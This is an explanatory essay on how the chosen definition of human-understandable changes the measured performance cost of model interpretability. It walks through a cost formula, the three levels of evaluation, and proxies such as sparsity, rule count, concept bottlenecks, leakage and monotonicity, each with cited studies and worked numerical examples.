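# How the definition of "human-understandable" changes the measured cost of legibility

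## What a legibility cost is and what it depends on

A machine learning model is a program that learns from data how to turn an input into an output, such as an apartment's size and location into a price, or a question into an essay. The people who build, buy or regulate models want them to perform well, and often also want to understand them, so that they can predict what a model will do or notice when it is wrong. *Legibility* is the degree to which people can understand a model or its output, under a stated definition. (Most of the research literature calls this interpretability or explainability.) Requiring legibility may rule out the model that performs best, and the *legibility cost* is the performance lost as a result.

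Researchers have disagreed for decades about how large the legibility cost is. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that they do not conflict for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, and adds that Breiman probably meant something narrower by "simple" than she does. Two people who define "simple" differently can report different costs for the same data without either being wrong.

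The *performance score* of a model measures how well it does its task, usually on examples that its developers kept out of training. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the score may be accuracy, the share of inputs that it sorts correctly. Higher accuracy is better. Many papers instead report an error or a loss, for which lower is better, so the difference between a better and a worse score has the opposite sign.

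A person studies a model through its *presentation*, which may be its formula, a diagram, an explanation, or only its outputs. The presentation can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of features such as square footage. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw a black box, a model whose inner workings the evaluator cannot see or cannot follow. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in how well the groups performed came from the presentation.

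### The cost formula

With these terms the cost becomes a subtraction:

$$C = \max_{m \in M} s(m) \;-\; \max_{\substack{m \in M \\ L(m;\,T,\,E,\,b)\, \ge\, p}} s(m)$$

- $M$ is the set of candidate models, each with the presentation that people will see, and $m$ is any one of them.
- $s(m)$ is the performance score of $m$.
- $T$ is the test of legibility.
- $E$ stands for the evaluators, the people (or a program standing in for them) who take the test.
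- $b$ is the time budget: how long the evaluators get to learn the model and to answer each question.
- $L(m; T, E, b)$ is the legibility score of $m$ under that test, with those evaluators and that budget.
- $p$ is the pass mark, the score at or above which a model counts as legible.

The legibility cost is the best score of any candidate minus the best score among the candidates that pass. If the best candidate classifies 90% of cases correctly and the best one that passes classifies 86%, the cost is 4 percentage points. Where legibility is a property that a program can compute from the model alone, such as its number of features, the formula doesn't need $E$ or $b$. If no candidate passes, the cost is undefined, and the measurer can report only that none passed.

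Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, use almost the same construction. They look for the model with the least error whose "interpretability loss" stays under a limit, then vary the limit to trace out a price. They specify that this price is for "our definition of interpretability on our dataset given a class of models". Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, reduce legibility to a yes-or-no judgement on each model, and concede that this doesn't account for people who judge differently. Including the evaluators and their time in the formula allows for those differences.

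### What follows from the formula alone

The cost cannot be negative, because the models that pass are some or all of the candidates, and the best of them can at most equal the best overall. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives a way to see when the cost is small. If any model that passes scores within a small margin of the best, the cost is no larger than that margin. Breiman observed that many data sets allow a large number of different, nearly equally good models, which he named the Rashomon effect. Rudin uses this observation against Breiman's conclusion, arguing that the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

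Raising the pass mark on a test can never lower the cost, because every model that reaches 90% also reaches 80%. Published curves do not always follow this rule. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes classifiers that predict from a weighted set of training examples, and treats a prediction as easier to inspect when a smaller share of the examples carries the weight. For each limit on that share, the paper reports the accuracy, averaged over 55 data sets, of the setting closest to the limit without exceeding it. At a limit of 100%, that setting weights all examples equally, and accuracy drops to a baseline of about 70%. Under the cost formula, a limit of 100% excludes nothing, so the most accurate settings, which put the weight on 11–29% of the examples, would still be available and the cost would be zero. Reading the cost directly from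 such a curve at its loosest limits will therefore overstate it.

It also follows that if one definition admits every model that another admits, it can't have a higher legibility cost. The dispute between Rudin and Breiman is roughly a case of this. Rudin takes Breiman's simple models to be linear models and the trees produced by CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits step by step without optimizing the whole tree. She accepts models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, including trees optimized as a whole and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The difference in predictive power is considerable. For example, in a linear model, an offender's predicted risk of reoffending has to change with age at a constant rate, while an additive model can let it fall and then level off. Rudin claims that these better legible models close the gap to black boxes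 on noisy problems, but she notes that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the input almost completely determines the right answer.

When neither of two definitions contains the other, either one can have the higher legibility cost. For example, a three-feature limit admits a complicated formula in three variables but excludes a plain sum of ten, while a requirement that models be plain sums does the reverse. The three-feature limit has the higher cost if ten features each matter a little, and the plain-sum requirement does if the outcome depends on how two features interact. The result can also depend on the data when understandability is tested on people. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Rawshan, Wang and Lim had 340 participants work out a neural network's decisions using either feature weights or a decision tree. Weights helped more on wine-quality data and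 the tree helped more on mushroom data, so a single pass mark could favour a different kind of model on each. Both data sets had only six features, and the size of the effect may not carry over to data sets with more. Rankings of model families are also unsettled. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability, whereas *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites an earlier study whose criteria ranked them low.

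The cost depends on the set of candidates as much as on the definition. Adding a black box that outperforms every other candidate raises the cost, even though the legible models are as good as before. A weak correlation between performance and legibility doesn't imply a low cost, because the formula uses only the best candidate overall and the best one that passes the legibility test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that vision foundation models, which are large general-purpose image networks, lead on the ImageNet classification benchmark but trail on interpretability to people, and that performance did not predict interpretability on any of the three tasks it examined. If the ImageNet leader fails the test and no model that passes can match its score, there is still a cost, whatever the correlation across the other models.

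The formula compares the best models in each set, but a measurer has only the models that a learning algorithm found. Dziugaite and colleagues show why this matters when data are scarce. Suppose the best possible model scores 90 and the best legible one 87, a true cost of 3 points. Training over the full set overfits and produces a model that scores 85. The legible set is smaller and leaves less room to overfit, so training there produces a model that scores 86. The measured cost is then minus 1 point. Limited computation can instead raise the measured cost. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a logical rule made of three short clauses, which is hard for an algorithm to find, although an equivalent but longer and less readable rule is easy to find. With ten yes-or-no inputs, the longer rule uses 8,000 derived variables.

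Nobody can train more than a few candidate large language models, so reported legibility costs come from comparing particular systems. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a layer of named concepts between the main network and the output. The layer brought a small penalty that stayed fixed across three orders of magnitude of computing power. They also report that their model Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the 10% figure reflects both the concept layer and less training. The comparison with and without the layer is much closer to the formula, but it measures the penalty for only one way of building a model, and the study did not use scores from a test with people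 to decide which models counted as legible.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability into three levels by how close they are to real use. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and evaluators check whether they catch more errors. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a property that a program can compute, such as tree depth or the number of non-zero weights, as a proxy for understanding.

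*Proxy definition* means the functionally-grounded level, and *human-grounded test* means the middle level, in which people do a simplified task. Trials with real users on the real task are still called application-grounded.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly where studies with people have already shown that the property matters, and they ask that the claim match the type of evaluation. Practice often falls short of this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of literature, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them (0.7%). They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such a test, so the true share is probably higher. They point out that it would still be only 7% if they had undercounted tenfold.

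Three tests with people recur in the experiments:

- *Forward simulation*: a person sees an input and predicts the model's output.
- *Counterfactual prediction*: a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed input.
- *Error detection*: a person must notice that the model's output is wrong.

"Counterfactual simulation" refers to two different tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person says what to change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the output for an input that was already edited, because that is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the prediction task to test explanations from language models, while Rawshan and colleagues returned to the editing task. A model's score on one task can't be used to predict whether it would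 pass on the other.

### Simulatability and "reasonable" time

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a demanding kind of legibility that he calls simulatability. It requires a person to be able to take the input and the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and work through every calculation behind the prediction in "reasonable" time. Hase and Bansal use the same word for a weaker requirement, that a person can predict what the model will do on new inputs. A person can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Someone who has watched a black box for long enough may predict it well without being able to carry out any step of its computation. Similarly, a person who could in principle do every step of a long sum may still estimate the answer poorly when there is no time to finish it.

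Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but says that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range. At five seconds per step, one minute allows 12 steps, about enough for a weighted sum of six features, while a thousand minutes, roughly two working days, allows 12,000 steps and a sum of 6,000 features. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself, since a big enough linear model or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Someone must also choose whether to count the whole model or only the part that a given input passes through. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) states a similar condition more formally, restricting a model to combinations of concepts that its user "can tractably reason about", but someone still has to decide what is tractable and for whom.

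How a model will be used should settle much of this. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a hospital bedside decision, which allows very little time, with a scientist's study of a model's outputs, which may take hours or days. More time usually lets more models pass, which lowers the cost, but the formula does not guarantee this because people can tire or talk themselves out of a right answer.

Measuring a legibility cost requires deciding whether to define legibility by a property of the model or by what people can do with it. A definition based on people also requires choosing the test, the evaluators and how much time they get. Under either definition, the candidates, performance score and pass mark used in the calculation must also be chosen.

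## Defining legibility by a property of the model

Under a proxy definition, a model $m$ counts as legible if $q(m) \le k$, where $q(m)$ is a quantity that a program computes from the model and $k$ is a limit the measurer chooses. The program can check thousands of candidate models in the time it takes to recruit one study participant, and two laboratories applying the same proxy to the same model will get the same answer. However, the measurer has to assume that $q(m)$ tracks what people can understand.

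Four proxies recur in the literature: sparsity, rule count, concept vocabularies and monotonicity.

### Sparsity: few features

The sparsity of a linear model with a weight $\beta_j$ for each feature $x_j$ is the number of weights that are not zero:

$$\|\beta\|_0 = |\{\,j : \beta_j \neq 0\,\}| \le k$$

Finding the most accurate model under this limit means searching through subsets of features, and the number of subsets grows very quickly. A popular shortcut, the lasso, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (the L1 penalty) to the error that training minimizes:

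$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

When the features are uncorrelated and share a common scale, the lasso penalty moves every weight towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, weights of 0.80, 0.25 and 0.06 become 0.70, 0.15 and 0. This removes one feature and raises the mean squared error by 0.0236. Only 0.0036 of that increase comes from losing the feature, and the other 0.02 comes from shrinking the two nonzero weights. Using the whole increase to measure the effect of dropping the feature therefore overstates it more than sixfold. Refitting the nonzero weights without the penalty removes the extra 0.02.

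A person can calculate a sparse linear model's output by hand and see which features cannot affect it, because their coefficients are zero. But sparsity doesn't determine what the other coefficients mean, because their values depend on which features the model includes. Bertsimas and colleagues give an artificial example that estimates a child's age from height and weight, two features with a correlation of 0.9. The best model has a coefficient of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight, with an error of 0.25. With only one feature allowed, the best model uses height alone, and the error is 0.42. The one-feature limit therefore has a legibility cost of 0.17 in added error. It also reduces the height coefficient by 40%, to about 1.27, even though the relationship between height and age in children is the same. Lipton warns of the same problem in medical data, where the association between vaccination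 and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

On real data, the cost of legibility can fall quickly as the limit on the number of features rises. Bertsimas and colleagues predicted average test scores in Californian schools from ten features. A model that used only the share of pupils with subsidized lunches had an error of 0.122, a four-feature model had 0.097, and the best possible linear model had 0.095. Limiting the model to one feature therefore adds at most 0.027 to the error, and limiting it to four adds at most 0.002.

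### Sparsity inside language models

Limiting the inputs makes little sense for a language model, since any word in a text may matter. Researchers limit the connections inside the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformer language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They used a hard limit rather than an L1 penalty. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero.

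The researchers measured legibility by the size of a circuit, the part of the network needed for one behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task to a fixed standard with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuit size was the number of connections between the remaining units. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word).

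The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. A circuit that handles nested brackets averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and in tests it did. But each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took roughly a researcher-day, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

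The 16-fold figure compares models of equal loss, so it cannot show whether sparsity worsens performance. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, so a developer with a fixed budget who uses sparse weights gets a much weaker model. When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the extra computation as substantial and reports difficulty in keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

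Other researchers have limited different parts of the network, with a far smaller penalty. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained models and removed attention edges, the links through which a transformer moves information from one position in the text to another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many units in a layer can be active at once, and fits a formula to the losses of small models with different limits and layer widths.

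| What the limit applies to | How far it went | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights (Gao and colleagues) | About 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models | 100–1,000 times the computing power at comparable capability |
| Attention edges in a 7-billion-parameter model (Draye and colleagues) | 0.44% of edges active | Loss of about 2.29 instead of 2.25 |
| Active units per layer (*Sparse Transformer*) | 8 instead of 64 | 2.3 times the width at equal loss |

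Keeping the width fixed would instead raise the loss by about 3%, according to the formula in *Sparse Transformer*. For the middle row, Draye and colleagues set a target loss in advance and let training remove as many edges as it could without exceeding it, so they measured how much sparsity was possible at that loss. All three rows report "sparsity", but the models in the lower two keep most of their weights. A person tracing a computation through them may find fewer connections between words but still has to work through dense matrices at each step.

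A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units for the sensible version with "she" and "he". Another test used sentences in which both people had the same gender, which the pruning data left out. The full model chose the right pronoun for 81% of these sentences, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong. Someone who studied such a circuit would therefore mispredict the model's choice on most of them. Drori blames the pruning method, not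 the sparse training. Drori's pruning was harsher than OpenAI's because it set removed units to zero instead of to their average.

Some evidence for the training itself doesn't depend on circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

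### Selections that encode the prediction

Sparsity can apply to an explanation as well as to a model. In one common design, a selector network takes the whole input and picks the few features that matter most for that case. A predictor network then produces the answer from those features alone. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features appear to account for the answer.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how badly this inference can fail. They trained such a pair on images of handwritten digits and let the selector choose only one pixel per image. The predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

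The position of a single pixel can distinguish ten digits, even though its shade cannot. The selector sees the full image, so it can classify the digit itself and then pick a pixel whose location stands for the result, for example one corner for a 3 and another for a 7. Because the two networks train together, the predictor learns the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution to the training problem under fairly ordinary conditions. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes every extra feature, then the optimum selects at most one feature. Digit images easily meet the second condition, since they have 784 pixels and only ten classes.

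Under a limit of one feature per explanation, this system would count as legible and its measured legibility cost would be small, although a person looking at the pixel learns nothing about why the image is a 7. Selectors trained this way also tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may make heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can pick the right scan for each patient without ever listing troponin, because its choice of scan already reveals the troponin result.

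To fix this, they score the selections with a separate network, trained on random subsets that keep each feature with a probability of one half. The subsets are unrelated to the answer, so this network never learns to infer the answer from which features were kept, and its scores depend only on the information in the selected values.

### Rule count: total size and path length

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. A decision tree has a test at each branching point, and each path from the top to a leaf is one rule. Lipton points out that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the work needed to reach one answer, so "few rules" can mean a limit on either the number of rules in the whole model or the number of comparisons a person makes to reach a single answer.

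A limit on a model's total size and a limit on the comparisons needed per answer can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A full binary tree of depth 7 has $2^7 = 128$ leaves, but any one answer takes 7 comparisons. A list of ten rules with one condition each is far smaller, but an input that fails the first nine rules takes 10.

| | Tree of depth 7 | List of ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in total | 128 | 10 |
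| Comparisons for one answer, at most | 7 | 10 |
| Average comparisons, if each rule in the list settles a tenth of cases | 7 | 5.5 |

Suppose the only candidates are the tree, which classifies 92% of cases correctly, and the list, which classifies 88%. A limit of 20 rules excludes the tree, which lowers the best available accuracy by 4 percentage points. A limit of 8 comparisons excludes only the list, so the best accuracy stays at 92%. If the second limit applied to the average number of comparisons instead of the maximum, both models would pass.

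Total size matters to an auditor who has to check that no rule in the model is unlawful. A clerk explaining one decision to one applicant needs only 1 of the tree's 128 rules, so path length matters more. Training programs can impose either limit by capping a tree's depth or number of leaves, or by adding a penalty for each leaf. Growing a tree one split at a time, as CART does, may miss the best tree of a given size and so overstate the accuracy lost to legibility. Bertsimas and colleagues describe an exact search that avoids this problem for small trees.

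They tried it on 50 iris flowers of two species, described by the length and width of their petals. Their preferred tree has three splits and misclassifies 2 flowers. The mistakes after each split add up to 9, which implies that the tree made 4 mistakes after one split and 3 after two. Stopping at one split would have misclassified 2 more of the 50 flowers, lowering accuracy by 4 percentage points on the flowers used to fit the tree. The data set is very small, and accuracy on new flowers might differ.

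The number of rules doesn't reflect their content. A second tree in the same example also has three splits and makes two mistakes, but its first split separates the species badly. A reader working down from the top therefore starts with a poor rule that only the later splits correct.

### A formal price built on steps

*The Price of Interpretability* tries to capture that difference. Bertsimas and colleagues treat a model as something that a person reads in steps, starting from an empty model. In a linear model a step changes one weight, and in a tree it adds one split. The complexity of a model is the smallest number of steps that leads to it. For linear models this equals the number of non-zero weights and for trees the number of splits, so the sparsity limit and the limit on a tree's total size become the same proxy with different steps. With $c(m)$ for the model's error and $\mathcal{L}(m)$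 for its interpretability loss (here, its complexity), the search behind their price is

$$\min_{m \in M} c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the limit.

To distinguish the good tree from the bad one, they replace the number of steps with a weighted sum of the errors along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(m) = \min_{\text{paths to } m} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k\, c(m_k)$$

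Here $m_k$ is the model after step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps in the path, and the minimum picks the easiest path. A large $\gamma$ favours models that take few steps, and a small $\gamma$ favours models whose first steps are already accurate.

In the model of children's ages, setting the coefficient for height first gives an intermediate error of 1.13. Setting the one for body weight first gives 4.74, because the resulting model estimates a lower age for heavier children, which makes no sense on its own. Both paths end at the same model, with an error of 0.25, so their totals with $\gamma = 1$ are 1.38 and 4.99. A third path sets the height coefficient to 1.70, then adds body weight, then corrects the height coefficient to 2.12. Its total is about 1.28, so it counts as the easiest of the three to follow despite having an extra step.

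This proxy is more thoughtful than a bare count, but the resulting price is harder to interpret. The sum includes the finished model's error, so a less accurate model counts as less legible for that reason alone, and accuracy affects both of the quantities being traded off. The researcher also chooses $\gamma$ by judgement about readers, without testing it on any. The method that traces the price minimizes a weighted sum of error and interpretability loss, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some of the best available models. At a limit where it misses one, the computed price is too high.

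### Concept vocabularies

Few features or few rules help only if the features mean something to the reader. A rule about the brightness of pixel 312 is short and useless. A concept vocabulary instead requires the model to base its answer on a fixed list of named properties. The standard design is the *concept bottleneck model*, which works as follows for photographs of birds:

1. A network $g$, the concept encoder, turns the photograph into one score per concept, such as 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "medium-sized".
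2. A second network $f$, the label predictor, receives those scores and nothing else, and outputs the species.
3. A person can read the scores and overwrite a wrong one, after which $f$ computes the species again.

A model meets this definition if it has the form $f(g(x))$ and each score approximates the presence of its named concept. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. Developers can train $f$ and $g$ separately on the true concept values, train $g$ first and then train $f$ on $g$'s scores, or train both at once by minimizing $\lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_y$. Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error on the concepts, $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error on the answer, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the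 concept error.

The performance loss grows as the vocabulary shrinks, because $f$ cannot distinguish two species that differ only in a missing concept. Parisini and colleagues measured the resulting limit on accuracy by giving $f$ the true concept values. On a standard set of bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 concepts, accuracy was 100% with the full vocabulary and 83.6% after they removed a large part of it. On images of skin lesions, it fell from 99.9% to 84.0%.

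Real models do worse than the ceiling because they also have to recognize the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for models trained on the same birds with 22 of the 112 concepts. A model that used only the 22 scores identified species with 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck reached 73.31%. If those were the two candidates, requiring every input to $f$ to have a name would lower accuracy by 25.7 percentage points.

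The cost of legibility also depends on which concepts people are willing to learn. A vocabulary usually contains concepts its users already have, but it could grow. For example, researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess program.

### Leakage

A named score can carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a model outputs 0.71 for "young" in some photographs and 0.74 in others. A person reads both as "young", but $f$ can use the difference as a signal about something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

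Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written $I(a; b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and model score $\hat c_i$, the leakage about the answer $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at a concept. If truly knowing whether a bird has black wings removes 10% of the uncertainty about its species, but the model's score for black wings removes 25%, the leakage is 0.15. A companion measure covers information about other concepts. Training $f$ and $g$ separately and rounding every score to 0 or 1 rules leakage out, usually at some cost in accuracy.

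A model can be highly accurate even when its answers depend on a signal hidden in its concept scores. On one artificial data set, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that recognized 99.3% and 99.5% of concepts correctly and gave the right answer about 99% of the time. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, and the other did 30 percentage points worse. A person who corrected the second model's concept scores would have made its answers less accurate, because $f$ had learned to depend on the hidden signal.

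Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often worth having. When a vocabulary is incomplete, the missing information has to reach $f$ another way. Training can keep it from interfering with the named concepts by also penalizing errors that remain once those concepts have their true values. The hybrid bird model, trained this way, recognized the 22 concepts nearly as well as the stricter model and was also more accurate after corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the stricter model. On these proxies the two models are about equally legible, so the 25.7-point cost disappears.

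The measured cost of legibility returns if the definition requires that a person could work out the model's answer from what is displayed. Nobody can do that for the hybrid from its 22 scores, because 500 unnamed numbers also feed into the result. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions when its vocabulary is incomplete. This is persuasive about the birds, since 22 concepts do not determine the species, but less so about the model. If $f$ receives only 22 yes-or-no values, those values fix its answer, right or wrong, and a patient person with the weights can compute it.

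A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four designs, each from a single training run. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The design with the least leakage scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a limit on leakage would accept it before the others.

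### Monotonicity

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the output:

$$x_j \le x'_j \;\text{ and }\; x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \neq j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

Reversing the last inequality gives the decreasing version. In a linear model, the constraint requires $\beta_j \ge 0$. A tree-learning algorithm can reject any split on the feature that gives a lower prediction to the side with higher feature values, then keep the predictions from later splits within bounds that preserve this order. In a neural network, developers can keep every weight on the paths from that input non-negative and use activation functions that never decrease. They can also penalize downward slopes at sampled points, but the model may still slope downward between those points.

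A monotonicity constraint lets a person predict the direction in which the output can move, but not the output itself or the size of the change. Suppose a lender's model is monotone in income and approves every application that scores at least 0.60. An applicant with a score of 0.55 gets a raise, and nothing else changes. The new score will be at least 0.55 but may still be below 0.60, so the applicant cannot tell whether the loan will be approved. An applicant who had scored 0.65 can be sure that a raise alone will not undo the approval. Monotonicity therefore settles only some counterfactual predictions. It does not help someone who has seen no outputs with forward simulation, and it does not help anyone predict the effect of a raise when another feature that matters gets worse.

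Defining legibility as monotonicity also places no limit on a model's size. A monotone model may add up the outputs of thousands of trees, so it can meet this definition while exceeding any reasonable limit on rules or features.

If the true relation is monotone, the constraint can have zero cost, because the best candidate already satisfies it and removing the candidates that violate it doesn't change the maximum in the cost formula. With limited data, the measured cost may be negative. Suppose the true repayment rates in three income bands are 70%, 80% and 82%, but a sample with equal numbers in each band shows 70%, 80% and 77%. An unconstrained model fits the dip and misses the third rate by 5 points, for a total squared error of 25. A monotone model has to give the upper two bands the same value, 78.5%, and misses their true rates by 1.5 and 3.5 points, for a total squared error of 14.5.

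A monotonicity constraint can raise the error a lot when the relation is not monotone, and intuition is a poor guide to whether it is. In the example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the best model for estimating children's age gives body weight a negative coefficient, because among children of the same height the heavier ones tend to be younger. Requiring that the estimate never fall as body weight rises may seem safe, since heavier children are usually older, but it forces that coefficient up to zero. This leaves height as the only feature and raises the error from 0.25 to 0.42, the same increase that the one-feature limit causes. Requiring the estimate to rise with height would not have raised the error.

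The data can also violate monotonicity in ways that a user would not want the model to learn. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would make the model fit the hospital records less well, and anyone who tested it on more records from the same hospitals would report a positive legibility cost. But if doctors used the unconstrained model to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

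## Whether these properties predict what people can do

A limit on nodes or features works as a definition of legibility only if people find the models under the limit easier to use. Researchers can partly check this assumption without recruiting participants, by comparing two proxies for legibility. If both track human understanding, they should roughly agree on which models are the most legible. If they disagree badly, at least one of them must be wrong for those models.

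### Proxies that pick different trees

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, compared four proxies on large collections of models that were already accurate enough to use. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three data sets, varying the training settings at random and rejecting any tree below an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 90% for an artificial data set, 95% for mushrooms that are edible or poisonous, and 80% for census records of people who earn more or less than $50,000 a year. The proxies were:

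- the number of nodes in the tree
- the number of features that the tree uses anywhere
- the average length of the path that an input takes through the tree
- the average number of different features on that path

The rank test measures where the best tree under one proxy falls when the same 500 trees are sorted by another proxy. A rank of 0 means that the same tree is best under both, and a rank of 200 means that about 200 trees score better under the second proxy. For some pairs, the best tree under one proxy ranked far down the list under the other. The pattern of disagreement on the artificial data looked quite different from the patterns on real data, which is a reason not to choose a proxy by testing it on made-up examples.

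In these collections, the choice of proxy affects which tree is selected more than how much accuracy is lost for legibility. The best census trees were 83% accurate and every census tree was at least 80% accurate, so any tree a proxy selects is at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the best. For the mushroom data, where the best trees made no mistakes, the loss is at most 5 points. Reporting only the lost accuracy could hide the fact that two proxies selected quite different trees.

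### Choosing trees by response time

To find out which trees people could actually use, Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict a tree's output with the tree in front of them, and timed them. Their human-interpretability score for model $m$ on input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{HIS}(x, m) = \max\bigl(0,\; t_{\max} - \bar t(x, m)\bigr)$$

where $\bar t(x, m)$ is the participants' mean response time and $t_{\max}$ is a cap. The score of a whole model is the average over a sample of inputs, and higher is better. The cap has to be high enough that only outliers exceed it. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20, 30 and 90 seconds on three inputs gets an average score of 23.3, while a tree that takes 45 seconds every time gets 15. The first tree wins even though it is slower on average, because the cap hides how long people struggled with the third input.

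Testing 500 trees on people would take too long, so a program selected which ones to test. After each quiz, it estimated response times for the untested trees from how similar they were to the tested ones. It then picked the tree with the lowest plausible time, meaning the estimate minus one standard deviation of its uncertainty. Each run had ten quizzes, each with eight questions about one tree. The participants were machine learning graduate students and postdocs, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, and the same people took every quiz in a run.

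Response times fell as the search went on. The program did not use the proxy scores, but it found trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and trees with few features on the census data. Someone who used node count for both data sets might therefore have missed the trees that people handled fastest on the census data. The final response times were about the same as for the best trees under the proxies, so a proxy would have worked equally well if anyone had known in advance which one to use.

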